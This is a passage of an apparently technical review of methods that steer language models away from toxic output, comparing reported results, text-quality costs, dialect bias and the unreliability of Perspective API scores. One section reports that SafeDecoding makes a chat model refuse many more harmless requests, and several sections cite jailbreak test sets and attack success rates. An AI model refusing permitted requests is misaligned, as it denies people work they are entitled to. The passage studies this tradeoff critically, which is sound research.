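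Here the steered model also writes the endings, whereas in Q♯ the base model does. The network therefore learns the average reward under steering rather than the soft value, which also subtracts a penalty for the divergence that the steering requires. In the three-token example at λ = 2, the average reward after A is 0.20 if the base model continues and 0.65 if the steered model does, and the soft value is 0.41. Using 0.65 would raise the probability of A to 0.43 and the share of toxic responses to 15.8%. This is slightly worse on the objective for whole responses than ordinary controlled decoding at the same λ. In theory, then, the method replaces a prediction that understates the benefit of later steering with one that overstates it.

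Liu and colleagues tested iterative value refinement on dialogues from the helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and a value network with about 1 billion. At a divergence of about 0.3, the method reached a reward of 1.75, compared with about 1.3 for FUDGE's training and about 1.5 for VAS, another method that learns from the base model's samples. GPT-4 preferred replies produced with iterative value refinement to the base model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for FUDGE and 68.5% for VAS.

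When the researchers used the same networks to choose among blocks of text, the reward was 2.8 with networks trained on base-model samples alone and 3.1 after the second round of training. A third round added little. More accurate scores on the prefixes that the steered model reaches seem to outweigh the theoretical flaw, at least at this moderate strength.

In a separate, more direct test of safety, the researchers trained value networks on 4,800 harmful questions disguised by various jailbreak methods and tested them on 200 others from the same collection. They again steered by choosing blocks, and an automated classifier judged the replies. The share of safe replies rose from 92.9% to as much as 97.5% for a Llama 3 model with safety training, and from 65.3% to as much as 86.2% for a version with that training removed.

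In both cases, the value network trained on the unprotected model's responses did better. Liu and colleagues suggest that those responses were more varied. Far more of them were probably unsafe, too, which would give the network more examples of the endings it had to predict, much as the paired toxic and harmless continuations did for rectification. The test included no scorer trained in the ordinary way, so choosing among blocks with any reasonable safety score may have contributed as much to the improvement as the repeated training did.

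## What less toxicity costs in text quality

Steering can make sentences clumsy or disjointed, and replies may drift from the prompt or fail to help the person who asked. The system may also write much the same thing every time. A toxicity score doesn't measure these problems, because an empty or evasive reply counts as non-toxic. In InferenceGuard's tests, for example, ARGS had a high safety rate although its replies received almost no reward.

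### What the usual measures miss

Perplexity is the most common check on quality, and it favours predictable text, including stock phrases. Each text is scored separately, so a system that always gives the same answer to a prompt is not penalised. Perplexity also averages over tokens. If a judging model gives 19 tokens a probability of 0.25 and one absurd token a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity is 5.9. A text in which every token has a probability of 0.17 gets the same score, although a reader would find the first text badly broken and the second only a little unusual.

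Perplexity can rise after a hostile prompt even when the writing is no worse. If the model used to measure perplexity assigns 95% probability to toxic continuations, all the harmless ones share the remaining 5%, however well written they are. Removing all toxic continuations would then raise the perplexity of a 20-token text by about 15%, if the harmless continuations are as varied as the toxic ones.

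The choice of judge matters too. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, scored the same unsteered text with a larger model from the writer's own family and with Qwen3-14B:

| Judge | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 2-2B | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model of the same family | 3.54 | 4.28 | 3.36 | 4.13 |
| Qwen3-14B for every writer | 4.46 | 4.09 | 5.31 | 5.07 |

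Llama looks more fluent than Qwen with the first kind of judge and less fluent with the second. Perplexities are therefore best compared between texts generated by the same model and scored by the same judge.

KL divergence doesn't show whether a change improved the text. If a model is equally likely to give a good reply and a bad one, shifting the odds to 90:10 gives a KL divergence of 0.37 nats, whichever reply becomes more likely. A small divergence doesn't indicate good text either if the base model writes badly. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, the unsteered Llama 3.2 base models had three-word repetition rates of 17% to 21%, compared with 3% to 7% for Qwen3, so staying close to those Llama models preserves the repetition.

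### How perplexity rises with steering strength

Reward-augmented decoding (RAD), which Deng and Raffel published in 2023, has become a standard point of comparison. Like controlled decoding, it uses a separate scoring model. For each of the most probable next tokens, this reward model scores the text with that token added, and the system raises the logits of the tokens with better scores. The reward model processes text only from left to right, so it can reuse its computation on the prefix as the text grows. λ again sets the strength of the steering.

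Saglam and Kalogerias reran RAD on newer models with 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Each model generated three 20-token continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, which makes sampling nearly deterministic. The first number in each cell is the highest Perspective score among the three, averaged over prompts, and the second is the perplexity under a larger model of the same family.

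| λ | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 2-2B | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.572 / 3.54 | 0.341 / 4.28 | 0.547 / 3.36 | 0.591 / 4.13 |
| 10 | 0.425 / 3.65 | 0.275 / 4.41 | 0.380 / 3.53 | 0.419 / 4.39 |
| 50 | 0.240 / 4.47 | 0.174 / 5.18 | 0.206 / 4.31 | 0.209 / 5.50 |
| 100 | 0.167 / 6.07 | 0.129 / 7.06 | 0.149 / 5.99 | 0.134 / 7.21 |
| 300 | 0.098 / 17.03 | 0.084 / 22.40 | 0.100 / 17.99 | 0.070 / 19.46 |
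| 500 | 0.078 / 30.02 | 0.072 / 47.23 | 0.089 / 30.30 | 0.062 / 35.79 |

On all four models, the first reductions in toxicity add little perplexity. With λ at 50, the share of prompts for which Llama wrote at least one toxic continuation fell from 62% to 14%, while perplexity rose by 26%. Some of that rise may occur because the judge model assigns a higher probability to toxic text. Reducing the share to 1% took a λ of 500 and made perplexity more than eight times as high as without steering, which is far too large a rise for that explanation. Between λ = 100 and λ = 300, each unit of toxicity removed from Llama's text added about 200 times as much perplexity as it did between λ = 0 and λ = 10. Rectification showed a milder version of this pattern, with the last tightening of its threshold adding the most perplexity.

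Errors in the reward model probably explain much of the damage at high λ, because the exponential magnifies them. With λ at 500, overestimating a token's score by only 0.01 makes its weight 148 times too high.

A fixed λ also affects prompts that need no steering. BOLD is a set of 23,679 openings designed to test for social bias, and without steering Llama wrote a toxic continuation for only 0.3% of them. RAD brought that rate to zero at λ = 10 with no loss of fluency. Raising λ further could not reduce it, but perplexity was 17% higher than without steering at λ = 100 and had tripled at λ = 500. On GPT-2 Large, the average maximum toxicity score on BOLD fell from 0.059 to 0.031 at λ = 100, then rose slightly to 0.035 at λ = 500.

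Steering can seem to improve the writing when quality is measured by the perplexity of ordinary samples. At a temperature of 1.0, RAD with λ at 50 lowered Qwen's perplexity from 7.59 to 6.47 and hardly changed its toxicity. Perplexity probably fell because RAD chooses only among the most probable tokens, which removes the unreliable tail. Top-k sampling without a reward model would have a similar effect, so a fair baseline would use the same cut-off.

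### A boundary inside the base model

*Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SASA, a method that doesn't need a separate reward model as RAD does. SASA instead uses the base model's internal representation of the text, a long list of numbers computed at the last token. The researchers run labelled toxic and harmless texts through the model and collect these representations. If each group follows a normal distribution and both have the same spread, the best boundary between them is flat, and a short formula gives it directly.

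Let $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ be the average representations of harmless and toxic texts, and Σ their shared covariance. For a prefix $s$ extended by token $a$, with representation $g(s,a)$, the signed distance from the boundary is

$$m(s,a) = \frac{w^\top\left(g(s,a) - b\right)}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-), \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar g_+ + \bar g_-)$$

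A positive distance puts the text on the harmless side. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which texts vary a great deal for other reasons. SASA turns the distances for all candidate tokens into shares $\rho(a \mid s)$ that add up to one, using the same exponential rule that turns logits into probabilities, and then samples from

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{\lambda \rho(a \mid s)}$$

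Ko and colleagues prove that this is the best trade-off between the expected share and the KL divergence. The proof is the one for controlled decoding with $\rho$ in place of the value, so it does not show whether $\rho$ is worth maximising. The distance describes the text up to and including the candidate token, as in GeDi, rather than the reward expected at the end.

In one example, the prompt is a stream of abuse that ends with "I wish you". Ordinary top-p sampling gives "die" a probability of 0.03. Of the 21 candidates, "die" has the most negative distance, and SASA reduces its probability to 0.003.

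Ko and colleagues report that SASA produced less toxic text than RAD on the challenging prompts, with a toxicity of 0.426 compared with 0.481, both at a perplexity of about 7.2. On AttaQ, a set of questions meant to provoke harmful answers, SASA did better on both measures, with a toxicity of 0.142 and a perplexity of 6.3, compared with 0.264 and 10.5 for RAD.

The rerun by Saglam and Kalogerias reversed the ranking. On Llama with the challenging prompts, SASA with λ at 500 lowered maximum toxicity only from 0.572 to 0.546, and perplexity rose to 6.42. RAD reached 0.167 at a perplexity of 6.07. SASA did better on Gemma, reaching 0.283, but at a perplexity of 11.77.

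SASA and RAD have to be compared at equal perplexity because the same λ has a weaker effect in SASA. SASA divides a total bonus of λ among all the candidate tokens, whereas RAD's bonus for a token doesn't shrink when there are more candidates.

Saglam and Kalogerias blame the low temperature. At 0.1, a token that was twice as probable as its rival becomes 1,024 times as probable, which SASA's adjustment may be too small to overcome. DExperts also had little effect on GPT-2 Large at this temperature, lowering maximum toxicity from 0.591 to 0.527. The results at a temperature of 1.0 support the explanation in part. With 25 continuations per prompt, GPT-2 Large gave the following:

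| Method | Maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.912 | 99.1% | 7.66 |
| SASA, λ = 50 | 0.501 | 57.6% | 11.53 |
| SASA, λ = 100 | 0.448 | 44.3% | 13.57 |
| RAD, λ = 50 | 0.519 | 48.5% | 10.79 |
| RAD, λ = 100 | 0.366 | 22.6% | 12.22 |

SASA clearly reduces toxicity here, but RAD with λ at 100 has both lower toxicity and lower perplexity than SASA at its strongest setting. On Qwen, SASA had almost no effect even at this temperature. The reversal may be partly due to the software, since Saglam and Kalogerias used an optimised version of RAD that performed better than the original. Anyone choosing between the two methods would have to test them with the model and temperature they plan to use.

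### Adjusting the prompt instead of the probabilities

Saglam and Kalogerias also propose a method of their own, TIDE, which needs no training. A language model converts each prompt token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before doing anything else. TIDE leaves the next-token probabilities alone and shifts these embeddings until the continuation is no longer toxic:

1. The system adds random noise to the prompt's embeddings to make 8 or 16 variants, and the model continues each one.
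2. A toxicity scorer rates every continuation.
3. The system estimates which direction lowers the score and moves the embeddings a fixed distance that way.
4. It stops when the continuation scores below 0.5, or after ten rounds.

If $X$ stands for the embeddings, $\Phi$ for the toxicity of the resulting continuation, $U_i$ for the random noise and σ for its size, the estimated uphill direction is

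$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \sigma U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\sigma}\,U_i$$

This average shifts toward the noise of any variant that makes the text more toxic, so the system steps in the opposite direction. The estimate uses only the scores, so the scorer can be a service such as the Perspective API.

The table compares TIDE with the RAD setting closest to it in perplexity, on the challenging prompts at a temperature of 0.1. Detoxify is an open-source scorer that TIDE did not use for steering.

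| Model | Method | Perplexity | Maximum toxicity, Perspective | Maximum toxicity, Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | TIDE | 5.21 | 0.184 | 0.123 |
| | RAD, λ = 75 | 5.19 | 0.194 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-4B | TIDE | 4.20 | 0.144 | 0.091 |
| | RAD, λ = 10 | 4.41 | 0.275 | 0.237 |
| Gemma 2-2B | TIDE | 4.57 | 0.151 | 0.112 |
| | RAD, λ = 50 | 4.31 | 0.206 | 0.145 |
| GPT-2 Large | TIDE | 5.53 | 0.156 | 0.114 |
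| | RAD, λ = 50 | 5.50 | 0.209 | 0.121 |

TIDE has a large advantage on Qwen and a moderate one on Gemma. On Llama the two methods are nearly tied, and TIDE's average toxicity across all three continuations is higher (0.164 versus 0.150). With Detoxify as the judge, the methods are also close on GPT-2.

The comparison favours TIDE because it is allowed to check its continuations with the Perspective API and keep adjusting until they pass, and the same API then grades the results. RAD has no such check. If it could resample whenever a continuation scored 0.5 or more, far fewer of its prompts would end up with a toxic continuation. Tests that measure quality only by perplexity are too limited to support Saglam and Kalogerias's suggestion that TIDE has largely solved detoxification for methods that steer through embeddings.

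TIDE interferes little with harmless prompts. On BOLD it took a single step, and Llama's perplexity was 3.77, compared with 3.79 without steering. It may interfere a good deal with the challenging prompts. The shifted embeddings always decoded back to the original words, but the method lets them turn up to 78 degrees from their original direction (a cosine similarity of 0.2). A continuation could therefore be fluent and harmless but respond to something other than what the user wrote. Measuring perplexity with a model that reads the real prompt would detect only part of this problem.

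### Contrasting the model's layers

A language model processes text in a few dozen layers, and normally only the last one produces the next-token probabilities. Applying the model's final calculation to an earlier layer's output shows what the model would have predicted at that point. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these early predictions to choose which tokens to suppress.

They look for three layers. The toxic layer is the one where the internal representations of a safe and an unsafe reply differ most. The safety layer is the one whose predictions differ most from the toxic layer's, and the hallucination layer is the one whose predictions differ most from the final layer's. Writing $q$ for the next-token probabilities at each layer, DSCD computes

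$$q_{\text{bad}} = q_{\text{halluc}} - q_{\text{safe}} + q_{\text{toxic}}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{q_{\text{bad}}(a \mid s)}$$

Suppose the final layer gives a slur a probability of 0.4 and a harmless word 0.3, and $q_{\text{bad}}$ is 0.5 for the slur and 0.1 for the harmless word. Dividing each probability by its $q_{\text{bad}}$ gives ratios of 0.8 and 3, so if these are the only two candidates, the slur's probability drops to 21%. Using the ratio alone would endanger fluency, because a nonsensical token with a tiny $q_{\text{bad}}$ could outrank every other token. DSCD therefore excludes any token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. The subtraction can also make $q_{\text{bad}}$ negative, which software has to correct before calculating a probability.

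DSCD has no setting for steering strength, so its results give single points rather than a curve. The main test used SafeEdit, a collection of jailbreak prompts. A classifier judged whether replies were safe, and Dong and colleagues averaged the results over several kinds of attack:

| Model | Safe replies, before and after | Fluency score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 57.5% → 65.9% | 7.33 → 6.87 |
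| Llama 2 7B uncensored | 36.0% → 50.9% | 6.85 → 6.37 |
| Qwen2 7B instruct | 42.1% → 57.9% | 7.82 → 7.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.3% → 51.3% | 7.22 → 6.03 |

These figures are for the more precise of two versions, which needs a safe and an unsafe reply to every prompt in order to find the toxic layer. The other version fixes the toxic layer in advance, so it could run on new prompts, but it usually made slightly fewer replies safe.

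Dong and colleagues claim state-of-the-art fluency, but their fluency score fell on all four models. In a separate comparison on Llama 2 7B chat, it hardly changed on most prompt sets and rose from 7.22 to 7.40 on SafeEdit, which contradicts the table above. The score is also hard to interpret. It is based on short word sequences, and scores of this type usually measure how varied the sequences are, so they fall when text is repetitive but also when a reply is short. An entropy measured in bits can't exceed about 4.3 for 20 sequences or 7.3 for 160, so a clear one-sentence refusal would score far lower than a long, rambling reply. Training the uncensored Llama model on safe replies lowered its score from 6.85 to 4.29, and Dong and colleagues note that such training makes replies shorter.

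When GPT-4o judged the replies in place of the classifier, DSCD's gain shrank from 8.4 to 2.9 percentage points on Llama 2 7B chat and from 15.9 to 4.9 on Qwen2. Dong and colleagues explain that the classifier mostly reacts to particular words. If so, part of the fluency loss came from changes in wording that left the meaning harmful.

DSCD did not lower scores on tests of ordinary questions. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday requests, a judge preferred Qwen2's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 41.8% of the time with DSCD, up from 39.3% without it. Qwen2's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, rose from 43.1% to 48.0%. Two other models also improved slightly on both tests. The gains are small, but they are some evidence that DSCD does not damage a model's general abilities.

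### Steering only the uncertain tokens

If steering damages text by interfering too often, a natural remedy is to interfere less. Ko and colleagues mention the possibility of adjusting only every few tokens. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* develops a more selective version, which steers only where the base model is unsure what to write. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution:

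$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$$

When the entropy is above a threshold, the system multiplies the probability of each of the ten most probable tokens by $e^{\lambda V(s,a)}$, the factor used in controlled decoding. Otherwise it samples from the base model. A threshold of about 1.0 worked best across models and tasks.

In the "grabbed" example, "her", "his" and "the" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is 1.03, so the system steers. When tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 and the system does not steer, even though A has an 80% risk of a toxic ending.

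Steering is skipped on confident predictions because they usually concern grammar or the second half of a word, where steering has little benefit but errors in the value model can still do harm. Suppose the base model gives the right token 95% and a wrong one 5%, and the value model scores the wrong one 3 points too high. With λ at 1, the wrong token's probability rises to just over 50%.

Of the gates compared, entropy did best overall and steering random tokens did worst. Steering only the first tokens did fairly well on harmful requests, where the opening often determines whether the model complies, but poorly on ordinary ones. Gates based on the model's attention patterns were inconsistent.

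The value model also differs from CD-FUDGE's, which learns to predict the final reward at every prefix. Here only the average of the predictions over a response of $T$ tokens has to match the reward:

$$\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V_\theta(s_t) - r\right)^2$$

This allows predictions to vary more within a response. When the researchers inserted "Banana elephant purple." halfway through replies, the new value model rated it 4.8 standard deviations below the surrounding text, compared with 1.3 for a model trained the usual way. It was less sensitive to repetition, rating a repeated sentence 1.8 standard deviations lower. It also scored better when steering every token. In theory, though, CD-FUDGE's targets lead to the true expected reward on average, while the new training may not, because values of 0 and 2 at two prefixes fit a reward of 1 just as well as values of 1 and 1.

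Most models performed best when the system steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. Harmful requests needed more steering than ordinary ones, because the base models were less certain how to continue them. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings from 1 to 10, each averaged over 100 prompts. The harmful requests come from HEx-PHI, a set of instructions that break AI companies' usage policies, and the ordinary ones from AlpacaEval. The last column shows ratings for the developer's own version of the model, trained to follow instructions.

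| Model and requests | Base model | Every token steered | Uncertain tokens steered | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

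Steering fewer tokens keeps nearly all the improvement on harmful requests. On ordinary requests it does slightly better than steering every token, most clearly for Qwen3-4B, which full steering made no more helpful. A reward model used as a second judge gave the same result for both Qwen models but scored sparse steering slightly lower for Llama on ordinary requests (1.37 versus 1.54). With only 100 prompts per test, most of these differences could be chance, so the safer conclusion is that much of the steering in standard controlled decoding is unnecessary.

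Llama remains far behind its instruction-trained version in text quality. The researchers attribute this to the base model's repetitive writing, which a method that chooses among the model's ten most likely tokens can't fully correct.

Steering also made the output less diverse. Moderate steering lowered its entropy, and raising λ from 0.5 to 4 lowered it further while the ratings levelled off or fell. The researchers describe the lower entropy as a sign of alignment, but it also leaves the model fewer ways to continue. They suggest that at high λ the distribution becomes sharper without becoming better.

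The gate has a serious weakness for detoxification, because the base model may be almost certain of a toxic token after a hostile prompt. If that token has a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative has 0.01, the entropy is 0.06 and the system does not steer. The researchers concede that some confident predictions may have large consequences, and they did not test the method on RealToxicityPrompts. Opening the gate when the predicted risk is high, as well as when entropy is high, would address the weakness, but the value model would then have to score more tokens.

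### Refusing harmless requests

The most obvious loss of helpfulness in a chat assistant is the refusal of harmless requests. Average ratings can hide these refusals, because better answers to other requests may raise the average. Counting how many harmless requests the assistant refuses with and without steering would measure the loss directly.

Dong and colleagues report something similar when they compare DSCD with SafeDecoding, which relies on an additional model trained for safety. They applied both methods to Llama 2 7B chat. For jailbreak prompts, their table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The same column has entries for AlpacaEval, whose requests are harmless, and the paper doesn't explain what success means there. Those entries are most plausibly the share of requests that the model answered instead of refusing.

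| Method | Successful attacks, PAIR jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18% | 93.9% |
| DSCD | 10% | 91.8% |
| SafeDecoding | 4% | 77.6% |

The percentages for harmless requests match 46, 45 and 38 answers out of 49. If those are the counts, DSCD lost one answer, which could easily be chance. SafeDecoding's loss of eight is less likely to be chance.

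How much this matters depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are jailbreaks of this kind and the rest are harmless. At the rates in the table, SafeDecoding would stop one or two additional attacks and refuse about 160 more harmless requests. DSCD would stop about one additional attack and refuse about 20 more harmless requests. Whether either tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful attack does, but a developer who measures only the attacks would not see the additional refusals.

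## Do lower toxicity scores mean less toxic text?

Most of the evidence for rectification, RAD, SASA and TIDE consists of lower scores from the Perspective API. Developers may accept some loss of fluency or helpfulness if people would also find the text less offensive, but that loss may bring no benefit if the text merely avoids words that the API associates with abuse. Human ratings suggest that large drops in the scores reflect real improvements, but that small differences between low scores mean little.

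### Human ratings after strong detoxification

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tested a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed toxic documents from its training data, steered it with PPLM, and filtered its output by sampling up to four times. Together, these measures lowered the toxicity probability from 87% to 8% on toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% on non-toxic ones.

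The researchers then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. High-scoring texts had become rare, so they included extra ones and weighted the results to compensate. Average human toxicity ratings mostly fell along with the API's scores, which is good evidence that the methods worked.

Among continuations that still scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as detoxification became stronger. After the strongest measures, most of these texts were false positives, and many simply mentioned a minority. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

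Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. The raters' agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The false alarms have a simple statistical explanation. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic and half harmless. If a score $s$ is the correct probability for such a set, and the share of toxic texts in another set is $w$, Bayes' rule gives

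$$\frac{P(\text{toxic})}{1 - P(\text{toxic})} = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{w}{1-w}$$

A score of 0.9 then means the following:

| Share of texts that are toxic | Chance that a text scoring 0.9 is toxic |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |

If detoxification changes how many texts are toxic but not what the toxic and harmless ones look like, then successful detoxification makes each remaining high score less likely to indicate a toxic text. Saglam and Kalogerias cite 88% agreement between the API and human raters at the 0.5 threshold, but overall agreement doesn't show how reliable the high scores are. If only 1% of texts are toxic, a scorer that rated every text harmless would agree with human raters 99% of the time.

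A drop in toxicity probability from 87% to 30% is hard to explain without a real improvement, but a drop from 2% to 1% might only mean that the model mentions gay people less often. Welbl and colleagues doubt that lowering scores that are already this low would make the text seem any less toxic to people.

### Dialects and identity terms

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how such errors affect the language model. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium: PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic text, and a filter that picks the least toxic of ten samples. They tested the models on non-toxic tweets in African American English (AAE) and versions of the same tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. They also collected non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

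Steering made the models worse at predicting all these tweets, especially those in AAE or with identity terms. PPLM made perplexity 2.1 times as high on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3 times as high on those with identity terms. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English. This ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers strengthened GeDi.

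The last figure is so large partly because perplexity is an exponential. The ratio corresponds to an average gap of 6.0 nats per token, compared with 1.1 before steering, and a few words that steering nearly bans can account for much of that gap. At its default strength, GeDi made perplexity almost infinite, so the researchers had to use a hundredth of that strength in their main comparison. Some of the increase also came from training the methods on news comments and testing them on tweets.

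A test with crowdworkers showed the same pattern in generated text. For each of 100 half-tweet prompts, three people compared a detoxified continuation with one from plain GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but more than 80% of the raters found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt. They preferred it for relevance only half as often on AAE prompts as on white-aligned ones. With 50 prompts per dialect shared among four methods, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

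Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that the methods learn from. Annotators who don't know AAE often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so the names of these groups appear more often in toxic comments than in non-toxic ones. A classifier learns both associations, and steering with it moves the model away from AAE and mentions of minorities as well as insults. Rectification's reward comes from the same kind of classifier, so rectification could have the same effect, but Cao and colleagues did not test for this.

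Welbl and colleagues also found that filtering the training data harmed predictions of AAE more than those of white-aligned English, and had a larger effect on text about actresses than on text about actors. When they used tweets as prompts, the API's toxicity figures were higher after AAE than after white-aligned English, both before detoxification (72% compared with 59%) and after it (22% compared with 14%). But human raters saw no clear difference in toxicity between the dialects in either case.

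Perplexity can miss this kind of harm when the method filters finished text. Suppose a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$. The probability of any given text then falls to no less than $\epsilon$ times its old value, so for a text of $n$ tokens the average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rises by at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

A filter could reject 99% of texts about women and still add at most 0.046 nats per token to the loss on 100-token texts, which raises perplexity by less than 5%. Welbl and colleagues proved this bound to warn that a small change in loss doesn't rule out a large bias. The same warning applies to best-of-K with a biased reward model.

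### Evidence from newer models

Both studies used models that are now several years old, and nobody seems to have repeated Xu and colleagues' test on current ones. The closest later work concerns reward models, which steer controlled decoding and best-of-K. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and rewrote them in AAE with a set of rules. All 17 reward models tested became less accurate at picking the better reply, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but scored the reply that revealed the number higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

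All 17 models also gave higher average scores to the original replies than to the rewritten ones. The rewriting may be partly responsible, because AAE speakers had rated texts produced with some of these rules as only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs written or translated by people, 11 of the 17 models gave the AAE version the higher average score. That test included no prompts, so it doesn't show how the models would score replies in a conversation. The evidence is therefore stronger for a loss of accuracy than for a general tendency to score AAE lower.

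Other results are mixed. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters favoured standard English continuations even after text in AAE. The models were instruction-tuned, but the result doesn't show that detoxification caused this preference. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safeguards answered AAE questions in even simpler language than the standard version, with readability scores 11% higher. The researchers suggest that safety training may reduce the model's tendency to change its style for AAE speakers. It is still unclear whether steering a modern model harms AAE speakers as much as steering GPT-2 did.

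### A scorer that kept changing

Jigsaw retrained the Perspective API periodically, often without announcing it, so the same text could get different scores in different years. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676, and the number of sentences in the most toxic quarter of the scale had fallen from 25,000 to 5,228.

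These changes also affected rankings. HELM, a public benchmark run by researchers at Stanford, ranked 37 language models by the share of their continuations that scored as toxic. It kept each model's old scores when it added new models. Rescoring moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd, although its text was the same. UDDIA, a detoxification method, had a reported expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but rescoring with a newer version of the API only months later gave 23.6%. Older methods' scores fell too, some by more, so UDDIA's advantage over them shrank.

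The results for plain GPT-2 may show the same drift. On non-toxic prompts, Gehman and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 48% in 2020, while Cao and colleagues reported 32.3% in 2023. Both used top-p sampling, but on different selections of prompts, so the API may not explain the whole difference.

Rescoring only the continuations creates another error by making a model look safer on toxic prompts than it is. About 10,000 prompts in the "toxic" group would now count as harmless, and they tend to produce milder continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the texts in a comparison at the same time. Saglam and Kalogerias did this for the RAD, SASA and TIDE results, so those are comparable with one another but not with numbers copied from older papers.

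### When the reward and the judge share errors

Scoring every text on the same day doesn't help if the steering method and the judge make the same mistakes. Suppose 40 of 100 texts are toxic, and a filter removes all of these except the 10% that its classifier misses. Four toxic texts remain among 64, or 6.3%. The measured rate would be 5.6% if the judge also missed 10% of toxic texts, but independently of the filter, and zero if it missed the same texts as the filter.

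Rectification avoids the most obvious form of this problem because its reward comes from a classifier separate from the API. But that classifier was trained on a public collection of labelled comments, and Hartmann and colleagues note that toxicity labels in public data usually derive from the annotation scheme behind the API. The prompts for rectification's training texts also came from Civil Comments, which Jigsaw used for a public competition. The classifier and the API are therefore likely to share some errors, such as treating identity terms as signs of abuse.

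The overlap probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since human raters also found rectified text less toxic than self-debiased text somewhat more often than the reverse. But it could explain why the raters' preference was weaker than expected from the API's scores.

The overlap is more direct for TIDE, since the API both guides it and scores its output. Detoxify, the second judge in those tests, helps guard against quirks found only in the API. But it was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it is likely to share the API's more basic errors. Human ratings, or a judge trained on unrelated labels, would be a better check.

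### Twenty tokens of web text

Welbl and colleagues found that the benchmark's usual 20-token continuations are often too short to judge. Cutting a text at a fixed length can also split its last word, so "assume" might become "ass" and trigger the classifier. When they generated longer continuations and removed unfinished sentences, the API's scores tended to agree better with human ratings.

Saglam and Kalogerias still used short continuations in 2026, generating 20 tokens per prompt. They chose models without safety training because such models are more likely to write something toxic. This is a reasonable way to compare steering methods, but it provides little evidence about how present-day assistants behave, since they are trained to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests. An assistant can do serious harm in polite language, for example by explaining how to carry out a cyberattack.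 Perspective's definition of toxicity covers rudeness and disrespect, so polite instructions would get a low score.

Jigsaw launched its toxicity-scoring API in 2017 with "people talking to each other" in mind, and developers began using it on generated text later, Jigsaw engineer Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew (2023). The API scores each text without the conversation around it. For example, "They deserved it" is mild on its own but vile as a reply to a description of a massacre. Hartmann and colleagues report that the API considers only the first 501 characters, fewer than a hundred words, so it would miss abuse in the third paragraph of a long answer.

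### The end of the Perspective API

Hartmann and colleagues identified 241 papers that use or study the API:

| Use of the API | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline in research on detecting toxicity or hate speech | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
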